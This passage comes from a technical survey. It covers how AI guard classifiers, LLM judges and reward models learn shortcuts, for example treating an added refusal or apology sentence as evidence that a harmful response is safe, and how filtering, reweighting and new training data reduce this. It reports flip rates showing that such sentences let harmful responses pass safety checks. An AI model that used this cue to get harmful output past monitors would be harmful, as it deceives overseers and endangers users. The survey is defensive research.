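Feng and colleagues then tried to repair seven of the guards without changing their weights by training, leaving out the two Aegis2 guards because they had little to repair. The method puts an on-off switch on each attention head, which moves information between words, and on each neuron, which processes information at a single word. It then looks for a way to divide these components into two groups. With only the first group on, the guard should give its normal verdicts on ordinary examples. With only the second on, it should reproduce the mistaken verdicts that refusal sentences cause. If $M$ is the setting of all the switches and $1-M$ is the reverse setting, the search minimises

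$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}(M) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}(1-M) + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

where the last term keeps the second group small. For most guards, the search used 300 harmful responses whose verdicts had flipped and 150 ordinary ones, half of them refusals. Feng and colleagues then permanently disabled the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

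The repair lowered the average flip rate to 3.4% and WildGuard's to 2.9%. The average fell from 20% to 4% on a second test set and from 17% to 4% on a third.

Some of this improvement may come from the guards flagging more responses. Averaged over the seven guards, the share of harmful responses caught rose from 72% to 77% while the F1 score barely changed, so false alarms must have increased too. The change is clearest in Llama Guard 3 1B, which caught 77% of harmful responses after the repair, up from 64%, but its scores imply that the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. A guard that flags more readily is harder to flip with any sentence. Feng and colleagues don't report repeating the control sentences after the repair, which would have shown how much this matters.

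A guard model can also have a low flip rate and still be poor at detecting harmful responses. With only neurons disabled in WildGuard, refusal sentences flipped none of its predictions, but it then caught just 30% of harmful responses.

There is better evidence that the guards can still recognise refusals after the repair. The five guards that label refusals recognised 96.9% of real ones, down from 98.9%. Added refusal sentences made them mislabel a harmful response as a refusal in 7.7% of cases, down from 25.3%. This suggests that recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety do not depend on exactly the same components, since disabling shared components should have damaged both.

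### Keywords in prompts

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined a different cue in guards that label prompts. They did not test the labelling of responses. In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. They found such patterns by ranking each word $w$ by its local mutual information with a label $y$:

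$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm measures how much the word raises the probability of the label, and the factor in front of it gives common words more weight than rare ones. Question marks and question words ranked highest for safe prompts.

Adding up to 100 safe-associated words to each of 683 harmful prompts raised WildGuard's misses to 20 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard's to 135. Judging by their ordinary scores on this benchmark, the two guards would have missed about 5 and 40 without the extra words. NemoGuard comes from the Aegis2 project, so training on Aegis2 doesn't seem to protect against every shortcut, even if it helps with refusals.

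Tasawong and colleagues also argue that WildGuard does worse when a benchmark's keywords differ from those in its training data. On XSTest, where safe prompts contain about as many safe-associated words as in training, 98% of the prompts WildGuard flagged as harmful were harmful. On OR-Bench, where safe prompts contain fewer than half as many, the figure was 40%. But OR-Bench consists largely of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, so it would be hard for other reasons too.

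Their own figures for XSTest also count against the idea that WildGuard mostly counts keywords. XSTest's harmful prompts contain slightly more safe-associated words than its safe prompts do (36% against 29%) and nearly the same share of harmful-associated words, so a keyword counter could not separate them. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts with very few false alarms, so it must have used a good deal of the prompts' meaning.

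Reducing WildGuard's reliance on keywords improved one measure of accuracy but worsened another. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, ran WildGuard on the result, and subtracted part of that output from the original one, reasoning that shuffling keeps the keywords but loses the meaning. With the correction for harmful-associated words at full strength, the share of flagged prompts that were actually harmful rose from 69% to 75%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 94% to 86%. The correction for safe-associated words had the opposite effect. The trade-off is not very surprising, because a shuffled request for a bomb recipe is still recognisably about bombs, so the subtraction removes legitimate evidence along with the shortcut.

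*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal states, here to detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, the probes' AUROC, the probability of ranking a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the probes were ranking most pairs backwards, which suggests that removing the words left or created a misleading cue. The probes clearly depended on those words, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much.

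### Judges that preferred an apology

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language-model judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. The text they added to responses both apologised and declined to answer, so the results can't separate the effect of an apology from that of a refusal.

In the tie test, a judge compared a response with the same response plus the apology. The correct verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the apologetic version minus the percentage for the original, so 100 means the judge always chose the apologetic version and −100 means it always chose the original.

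The second test used pairs of responses from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured the change in how often that model won. In both tests, they averaged the results over the two orders in which a judge could read the responses.

| Judge | Tie test | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
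| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

Like the style-only pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the tie test exaggerates weak preferences. Mistral Large, for example, favoured the apology by 39 points when the responses were otherwise identical, but by only 1 point when they came from different models. Still, a shift of 10 to 15 points is enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

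Other additions had much smaller effects in the second test. A friendly offer of further help changed win rates by at most 2 points, and a fake citation lowered them by up to 8 points. The judges were therefore not just rewarding extra text. Random variation can't explain the shifts either, since rerunning the same comparisons changed each model's win rate by less than 1 point.

The apology made Command R less likely to prefer a response in both tests, and it had almost no effect on Command R Plus. Both models come from Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant worked. The two researchers don't establish why these models differ from the rest, but their results show that a language model can judge safety without preferring apologies.

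Agreement with human raters did not reliably predict which judges would be hard to sway. Agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, and larger models tended to agree with people more but were not consistently harder to sway. If most safe responses in a test set apologise, a judge can agree with the human labels by recognising apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried majority votes among judges. A panel of three, chosen partly because their biases pointed in different directions, did better than most single judges, but apologies still influenced it.

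### Newer judges

All 11 of those judges date from 2023 or 2024. In September 2026, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, published a test that includes some newer ones, along with two guard classifiers. They added fixed pieces of text to 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, without altering the responses themselves, and had most of the systems score the unedited responses three times to see how often their verdicts changed by chance. These are the results for the addition that contained a refusal:

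| System | Correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed | Responses with inconsistent verdicts on identical input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard) | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (guard) | 0.3% | 1.5% |

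(The consistency figure for Llama Guard 4 comes from edited responses, since its host did not allow the repeat run.)

Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 changed their verdicts clearly more often than chance would explain. GPT-4o-mini, the only judge in both studies, favoured refusals in both. The added text reframed the harmful content as well as refusing, so the refusal alone may not explain the 19.9%. Another addition, without a refusal, changed Llama Guard 4's verdicts more often (12.3%) but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. Additions that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and moralising remarks, flipped about 2% of verdicts on these two systems and fewer on the other language models.

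So apologies and refusals probably mislead newer judges much less than they misled the judges of 2024. The evidence is narrow, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 is more than a year old, and Zhou and colleagues asked for a verdict on one response at a time. A judge that reliably labels a harmful response "unsafe" with or without an apology might still pick the apologetic version when comparing the two.

The stricter instructions told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content. This cut the flip rate more than tenfold, even though the general instructions had already warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly kept to their own standard of what is unsafe when given safety policies that departed from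 the usual ones. The two results need not conflict, because the stricter instructions told GPT-4o-mini to apply a familiar standard more carefully, whereas the policies required judges to replace the standard. The paper did not test apologies.

### From verdicts to reward scores

A guard's flip rate depends on how strongly it responds to a cue and how far its original score was from the decision threshold. Suppose a guard gives three harmful responses log odds of 1, 3 and 8 of being harmful, and adding a refusal sentence lowers each by 4. The first two verdicts flip to safe, but the third stays harmful. A reward model with the same sensitivity would add 4 points to all three scores, and RLHF would encourage the sentence in every case. A low flip rate in a guard is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model trained on similar data doesn't rely on the cue.

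A high flip rate in guard models doesn't translate directly to reward models either. A reward model usually learns from comparisons, and if both responses in a pair contain a refusal sentence, the 4 points cancel out. Its training pairs may also include needless refusals as rejected responses. Guard data have no obvious equivalent, because a needless refusal is still unharmful. The best reason to expect a similar shortcut in reward models is that developers build the data for both in similar ways, sometimes from the same datasets.

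The results on judges matter for reward models mainly because judges can supply the training labels. A developer may use a judge to decide which of two responses is labelled as chosen, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional AI*. If the two responses were about equally harmful, a judge like GPT-4 Turbo would tend to choose the one with the apology, and a reward model that fitted those labels accurately could learn to favour apologies. The judges' preference for apologies is little evidence of what a reward model would learn from a particular set of safety pairs, because the judges were not trained on such a set.

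### Evidence from inside and outside reward models

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) give an early example of a safety score going wrong. To measure how harmful chatbots' responses were, they trained a DeBERTa model to predict human scores from 0 to 4 for conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke harmful answers. They call it a reward model, but it learned from single scored conversations instead of preference pairs, and higher scores mean more harm.

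Bianchi and colleagues' first model rated ordinary answers to ordinary instructions as harmful, along with sound advice about physical safety. They blame the training data, which contained only hostile questions. In such data, a response that does what the user asked is often the harmful one. They then trained a second model with 2,000 ordinary helpful examples added, all scored 0 for harmfulness, and it gave ordinary answers low scores.

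This is better evidence about cause than the comparison between guards, because the added examples were the main difference between the two models. But it doesn't identify the cue. The first model might have reacted to compliance, or behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar prompts. The second might have learned to give low scores to anything that resembled the added examples. The model is also old and small, and the study has no bearing on apologies.

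Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied models that fit the usual definition. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They analyzed the models with a sparse autoencoder rather than testing them with added refusal sentences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. Theirs had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

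To find the features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation in the chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with its total in the rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the leading features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating.

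The rating can't separate the shortcut from legitimate evidence, because the instructions give "unsafe content or refusal" as examples of a 5. A feature that detects stock refusals and one that detects instructions for hacking would both qualify for a 5. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet its score of 0.59 means that it was at least 3.9 times as active in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones. This could be because the feature responds to refusals that name the harmful request, but that is only a guess.

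In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues tested whether one feature affects the reward. GPT-4o's description of this feature includes refusing to take part in harmful activities, promoting peace and discouraging violence. Multiplying its activation by five raised the scores of the chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs, compared with 0.02 points in 20 general chat pairs. So the reward depends on something related to refusals and moral language. In a separate test on a single pair, the chosen response gained 1.2 points and the rejected one gained nothing. This result is hard to interpret because multiplying the activation has no effect when the feature is inactive. A harmful response containing a refusal would be a useful test, but they did not try one.

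They also ranked the training pairs by how strongly the 32 features favoured the chosen response, reversed the labels of the top 0.5%, and trained a new reward model. This changed only about 500 pairs, but the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's Safety section fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, while its Chat accuracy barely moved. Reversing the same number of labels at random had no such effect. A few hundred pairs with a strong contrast in these features can therefore strongly affect a reward model's safety rankings, whether the features represent harm, refusals or both.

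Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised Safety accuracy to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Some low-ranked pairs may be valuable, though Shi and colleagues treat them as noise. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The chosen response helps, the rejected one refuses, and the pair gets a strongly negative score. Pairs like this teach a reward model that a refusal can be the worse response, so removing them could strengthen the refusal shortcut while accuracy improves elsewhere.

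Another open reward model, ArmoRM, computes 19 labelled scores for each response, including one for safety, and combines them into a single reward. In an informal audit, the safety score alone was higher for the preferred response in 85% of RewardBench pairs, but in only 52% of 800 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data. The second figure may be lower because the Anthropic data mix comparisons about harm with comparisons about helpfulness.

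The safety score's high accuracy does not prove that it measures harm. It reached 87% and 95% on RewardBench's two sets of dangerous and offensive requests, but the chosen response in these sets is a refusal, so a score that only detected refusals could do equally well. The audit also used about 200 pairs from another dataset in which human ratings differed substantially in helpfulness but little in the other qualities rated. In these pairs, the safety score was higher for the more helpful response 71% of the time, compared with 67% for ArmoRM's own helpfulness score. Giving the safety score more weight would therefore partly reward helpfulness.

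## Adversarial filtering: removing the pairs that a weak model can solve

Unlike the tests described so far, which only check for shortcuts, adversarial filtering changes the training data. A developer trains weak models on part of a dataset, finds which of the other examples the models predict correctly, and removes those, on the theory that an example a weak model can solve probably contains an artifact.

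### From SWAG to WinoGrande

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to build a multiple-choice test. Each question gives the start of a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and asks which of four endings comes next. The right ending usually came from a real video caption. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each scene, so a classifier might have found the right one just by recognising machine-written prose.

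To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on a random 80% of the questions and ran it on the rest. Wherever it easily rejected a wrong ending, they replaced that ending with a harder one from the pool. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance, while people still got 88% of the finished questions right. They gave the classifier features such as length and word choice, but not the sentence that set the scene, because they wanted to remove only stylistic clues, even though some endings, such as riding a horse using a hose, are implausible in any scene.

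*HellaSwag* (2019) repeated the process with stronger models. Both projects needed a large supply of replacement endings and had to retrain their models in every round. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) avoided both requirements with an algorithm called AFLite, which only deletes examples. Its questions ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to. For example, if Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, who had less time to get ready for school?

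AFLite reduced about 47,000 of these questions to 12,282. Many of the deleted questions could be solved by matching words with similar connotations, such as "weak" with "beginners' wall". A simpler filter based on correlations between single words and answers missed most of this pattern. The gap between the two answers' embeddings, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, fell from 2.53 to 2.42 with the word filter and to 0.12 with AFLite.

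### How AFLite works

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the general version:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the data and set that sample aside. Use the model to turn every other example into an embedding, a list of numbers that stays fixed from then on.
2. Split the examples at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the training part and record its prediction for each held-out example.
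3. Repeat step 2 many times with new random splits.
4. Give each example $i$ a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}$$

5. Remove the $k$ examples with the highest scores, but only those that reach a threshold $\tau$.
6. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when a pass removes fewer than $k$ examples or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

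On SNLI, they used 64 classifiers per pass, 50,000 training examples for each classifier, $k = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.75$. These are the accuracies before and after filtering, with a random sample of the same size for comparison:

| | All of SNLI (550,000 training examples) | Random 92,000 | 92,000 left by AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
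| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Repeating the filtering matters, because RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues filtered the data to the same size with a single model in a single pass.

These figures show that the remaining examples are harder, but not that they train better models. To find out whether they do, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 examples and tested it on other datasets. On the three parts of HANS, where word overlap points to the wrong answer, filtering raised accuracy from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. Training on a random 182,000 examples gave only 57%, 20% and 14%. Filtering helped most where a known artifact would mislead the model. On tests of knowledge, logic and tolerance of typos, it changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction.

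### Adapting it to preference pairs

No published study appears to have run AFLite on safety preference pairs, but the adaptation is simple. As in the partial-input baselines, the developer can represent a pair by the difference between its two responses, here the difference between their embeddings,

$$v = \Phi(x, y_1) - \Phi(x, y_2)$$

and train the classifier to predict whether $y_1$ is the chosen response. The order of the two responses has to be random. If the chosen response always came first, a classifier could solve every pair by answering "first", and AFLite would treat the whole dataset as predictable. The random splits should also keep all pairs for a prompt and its paraphrases together, as in those baselines.

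This example uses the invented set of 1,000 pairs, with an embedding that is a single number, 1 if a response contains a refusal sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Each classifier trains on 100 pairs and has no constant term. Each pass removes up to 100 pairs, and the threshold is 0.75. Ties again count as half right.

| Refusal sentence appears in | Pairs | Predictability score | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
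| The safe response only | 882 | 1 | 0 |
| The harmful response only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 18 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Neither | 98 | 0.5 | 98 |

Eight passes remove 100 pairs each. The ninth removes the last 82 and ends the process, because 82 is less than 100. (With 98 removals per pass, 882 would divide evenly and a tenth pass would follow. It would probably remove the two reversed pairs as well, since a classifier trained on one of them predicts the other.)

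A reward for refusal sentences ranked 94% of the original pairs correctly but ranks only 49% of the remaining 118 correctly. By that measure the filter worked, but it went too far. The reward ties on all but two of the remaining pairs, and in both of those the refusal sentence is in the harmful response. The best weight for refusals is therefore now negative, which is wrong, although two pairs have only a weak effect. Keeping 2 of the 882 easy pairs would have balanced the data.

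The filter also removed 882 of the 900 pairs in which the safe response refuses. In the other 18, the harmful response refuses too. Those pairs are excellent for training a reward model to base its score on more than the refusal, but there are few of them, and no remaining pair shows a plain refusal preferred to a plain harmful answer.

Filtering removes the reward for refusing and shortens each pass through the data, but it adds no information about harm and does not strengthen the training signal for it. At the start of training, the 118 pairs left after filtering push the weight on a harmfulness feature upwards with a total strength of 59. The full dataset still pushes it upwards with a strength of 62 after the refusal weight has reached 6.1.

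### Easy for the right reason

Real embeddings contain much more than one refusal feature. If one of the numbers in an embedding measured harm perfectly, linear classifiers would solve all 1,000 pairs, and AFLite would keep deleting pairs until it reached the minimum size. Some pairs are easy to rank for good reason, such as a refusal paired with working instructions for a nerve agent.

Le Bras and colleagues accept that their filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy, and the 10-point drop in human accuracy on SNLI is consistent with this. How much the filter removes depends on the embedding model. RoBERTa got 78.9% on the 138,000 training examples left by older GloVe-based embeddings, 71.4% on the 109,000 left by BERT's, and 62.6% on the 92,000 left by its own. Embeddings from a current language model probably make harm even easier to detect, so using them could make the filter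 worse for safety data.

It would be better to follow Zellers and colleagues and give the weak model only features that reveal little about harm, such as length, function words or the first ten tokens, which are also the inputs of the narrower partial-input baselines. Another option is z-filtering, from *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), which rejects examples that contribute to strong correlations between the label and features that should be irrelevant to it. With either method, many of the removed pairs will still be clear cases of harm, because clear cases in safety data often include a stock refusal.

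### Mislabelled pairs survive

Suppose that 5% of the labels in the invented set are wrong, at random. About 44 of the 882 easy pairs are then mislabelled and no longer look easy. The filter removes the other 838 and leaves 162 pairs, of which about 50 are mislabelled. The error rate rises from 5% to 31%.

The filter keeps a mislabeled pair when the artifact predicts the correct label. If the artifact predicts the wrong label, a weak model can easily match that label, so the filter removes the pair. This probably explains why AFLite removed most of the flipped examples when Le Bras and colleagues flipped some labels in an artificial dataset.

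Hard examples in real NLI data seem to include many errors. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* also describes the opposite kind of filter, which discards generated examples if a trained model assigns their labels low probability. Most of the discarded examples were ungrammatical or had the wrong label.

Safety labels can be poor too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two widely used preference datasets. The model judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF safe. These labels aren't all wrong for a reward model, which should still score the less harmful of two bad responses higher. But a developer should check the labels before filtering, because filtering will increase the share of mislabeled pairs.

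### Filtering a test set

Researchers filter a training set to get a reward model that judges harm better, and filter a test set to get a score that separates reward models that judge harm from those that use a shortcut. Le Bras and colleagues filtered both in their main SNLI experiment, so training and test examples still came from the same distribution.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered only the evaluation data. They ran AFLite on four datasets, using embeddings from each of 18 models in turn and training the weak classifiers on separate data. Embeddings from stronger models produced harder tests. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model's embeddings, none scored above 45% (chance is about 33%).

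The ranking of the 18 models also depended on which model was used for filtering. A model nearly always dropped several places when the filter used embeddings from the same pretrained model. The stronger the filter, the less the human annotators had agreed on the labels of the examples it kept.

Phang and colleagues partly defend adversarial filtering. They argue that rankings should become noisier when every model is close to chance, and that disputed examples can be useful if the test compares a model's predictions with the spread of human answers instead of the majority label. They still advise against measuring difficulty with the same model that did the filtering. For a safety test, this means filtering with a model that isn't the base of any reward model being tested.

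*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues against adversarial filtering for benchmarks altogether. It recommends tests that cover all the relevant phenomena, have consistent labels and contain enough examples to detect real differences. A test made only of pairs that some model gets wrong can easily fail all three requirements.

Even a simple filter can remove the examples needed to test for a shortcut. *RMGAP* used pattern matching to exclude safety items containing standard refusal phrases. This stops reward models from using the phrases to identify the correct answer, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether a model overvalues those phrases. It is safer to keep the full test set and report accuracy on easy and hard pairs separately.

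### How much to remove

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a dilemma in which too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful information. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) encountered both problems on SNLI. They deleted training examples whose hypotheses contained phrases strongly tied to one label, then retrained InferSent, an older model. Their "hard" test examples contain phrases associated with the wrong label.

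| Deleted if a phrase has one label more than | Data left | Hard examples | Hard examples, random data of the same size | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing deleted) | 100% | 58.9% | – | 84.5% |
| 70% of the time | 43.8% | 61.5% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| 50% of the time | 4.0% | 56.0% | 48.7% | 66.9% |

Moderate filtering improved performance slightly on the hard examples but reduced it by more on the full test set. Strict filtering was worse than no filtering on both, though it was better than random deletion on the hard examples.

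In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that filtering hides the subtler artifacts, since a model can still learn them but researchers can no longer track them. For research, they instead propose training on the easy examples and testing on those that contradict the artifacts. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with one of their three ways of dividing the data and by 32 points with another. Applied to safety, this would mean training on easy pairs like the 882 and testing on pairs like the other 118. This would be a demanding test of a training method but a bad way to build a production reward model.

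### Filtering compared with reweighting

Filtering gives a pair a weight of zero. Reweighting keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by a weight $u_i$:

$$-\sum_i u_i \ln \sigma(\Delta_i)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. In the invented set, giving each of the 882 easy pairs a weight of 1/441 makes them count as much in total as the 2 reversed pairs. The best weight for refusals is then exactly zero, so this avoids the overshoot, and the plain refusals stay in the data.

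A developer could also give each reversed pair a weight of 441 and leave the others unchanged. In theory, the best refusal weight is again zero. But a large neural network can memorise the two reversed pairs, whatever their weight, and use refusals to rank all the others. Le Bras and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Sagawa and others that supports discarding majority-group examples over upweighting the minority when the goal is a low error rate in the group where the model does worst. Filtering is therefore cruder than reweighting but harder for a large model to get around. Both methods fail if the data contain almost no counterexamples, as is the case here.

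### The nearest experiments on safety and preference data

The closest application to safety used a classifier for toxic tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ran AFLite on a dataset of 86,000 tweets and kept a third of the training data. The correlation between swearing and the "toxic" label fell from 0.67 to 0.60, but the classifier's behaviour did not improve. After training on the filtered data, it wrongly flagged 68% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words, compared with 65% after training on all the data and 67% after training on a random third.

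They also trained a classifier together with a second one that saw only the swear words, so that the first would rely on other evidence. This cut the false alarms to 44% but lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 90%. A weaker correlation in the filtered data evidently does not guarantee a less biased model, so a developer who filters preference pairs should still test the finished reward model with contrast sets.

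Researchers who work on preference data often do the opposite and remove the hardest pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with DPO on general preference pairs and got better results after removing the hardest 40% or 50%. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so they concluded that most of these pairs were too difficult for the chatbot rather than mislabelled. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues measured the general quality of answers and did not test for shortcuts, so their findings don't contradict the results on HANS.

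*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps a pair's label if two existing reward models agree with it and reverses the label if they don't. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, so the reversals mostly corrected real mistakes. But if both reward models had learned to reward refusals, the pipeline would wrongly reverse the labels of the only two invented safety pairs that contradict the shortcut.

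*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a method closer to adversarial filtering of reward-model data. It generates extra preference pairs and keeps only those for which a baseline reward model gives the correct answer a probability below 80%. It leaves the original pairs unfiltered, so the reward model trains on harder examples without losing the clear ones.

Kumar and colleagues also keep the easy pairs. They ranked pairs by difficulty, using fixed embeddings to measure whether an untrained chatbot's answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe response. They then trained with DPO from the easiest pairs to the hardest. This ordering alone lowered the average rate of harmful responses on three unfamiliar test sets from 23.5% to 19.3%. Their full method, which also introduces harder pairs gradually and updates the reference model between stages, lowered it to 9.9%. They trained chatbots,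 not separate reward models, and did not test whether the easy pairs had taught a refusal shortcut.

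## Changes to data and training that reduce shortcut reliance

Filtering and reweighting use only the pairs already in a dataset, and the usual safety datasets contain almost no pairs that would correct a refusal shortcut. A developer can instead write such pairs, or change the training so that a reward model gains less from the shortcut.

### Filling in the missing combinations

The most obvious gap in the training data is harmful responses that contain a refusal sentence. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the sentence appears only in the safe response in 882 pairs and only in the harmful response in 2. Adding 100 pairs of the second kind lowers the best-fitting reward for the sentence from 6.1 to $\ln(882/102)$, about 2.2, and adding 880 lowers it to zero. Adding more than 880 makes it negative, so the reward model would give responses lower scores for containing the sentence.

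These pairs are easy to make, since a program can insert a refusal sentence into an existing harmful response. But if the program inserts refusals only into harmful responses, a refusal followed by more text becomes a new sign of harm. The developer therefore also needs safe responses in which a refusal sentence comes before harmless content, like the message to the grandmother about concert tickets.

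The wording and position of the refusal sentence should vary too. Feng and colleagues found that refusals mislead guard classifiers at the start, middle, or end of a response. In the worst of six combinations of test set and position, added refusals flipped WildGuard's classification of 59% of harmful responses.

Because the new pairs have dangerous prompts, training on them also penalizes the combined shortcut of rewarding refusals only after such prompts. It doesn't address shortcuts based on response length or the generators' styles.

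### Safe responses that take different forms

NVIDIA instead changed the safe responses in Aegis2, the dataset used to train the two guards that refusals barely affected. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aegis2.0* that Mistral-7B wrote most of the responses and complied with many harmful requests, so the data had few refusals. They added 5,200 safe responses from a Gemma model, which make up about 30% of the responses in the dataset, and instructed Gemma to use several strategies besides refusing directly.

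The invented set shows why this could help even without adding harmful responses that refuse. Suppose the share of safe responses with a refusal sentence falls from 90% to 20%, while the share of harmful ones stays at 2%. The best reward for refusing then falls from 6.1 to 2.5, and ranking by refusals alone is right for 59% of pairs instead of 94%. Rewarding refusals still helps, but it separates far fewer pairs, so training pushes the model much harder to learn about harm. Once the model has learned to reward refusals, the pairs still push a harmfulness feature upwards with a total strength of 424, compared with 62 before.

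Changing the training data need not lower ordinary accuracy. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model as a guard separately on Aegis2 and WildGuardMix. Its average F1 on responses was 0.852 with Aegis2 and 0.836 with WildGuardMix.

Aegis2 may still contain two artifacts. Gemma wrote all the added responses, so its style predicts safety. Also, where human annotators had labeled a conversation unsafe, a jury of three language models labeled whether the response itself was harmful. Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury by how well its labels correlated with those of WildGuard, the guard model that refusals misled most often. Some labels may therefore contain WildGuard's mistakes, although the low flip rates of the Aegis2 guards suggest that this did little damage.

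### Length, hedging and authorship

Puri and Prakash's matched advice pairs show that a developer can remove most differences in length and hedging between two pieces of advice, but a refusal and a procedure are harder to match. Making a refusal as long as a 400-word procedure requires padding, which could itself become a cue. Developers can more easily balance the data so that the safe response is longer in about half of the pairs and shorter in the rest. On average, length then no longer predicts which response is safe, but the reward model can still use wording or authorship.

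Having each generator write both safe and harmful responses reduces the reward model's reliance on authorship. If model A writes the safe responses and model B the harmful ones, swapping their roles in 10% of pairs lowers the best-fitting reward for A's style from unlimited to $\ln 9$, about 2.2. Swapping them in half the pairs lowers it to zero. This method doesn't require a description of A's style, but it doesn't remove habits that the generators share or traces of the instruction to be harmful.

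### Borrowing responses from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to balance every artifact at once, including ones nobody has noticed. In their causal graph, a pair of responses can affect the preference label through how well each response serves the prompt, or through "context-free artifacts", such as length or a stock opening, which depend on the responses alone. If the two always favour the same response, the data can't show whether the artifacts affect the label.

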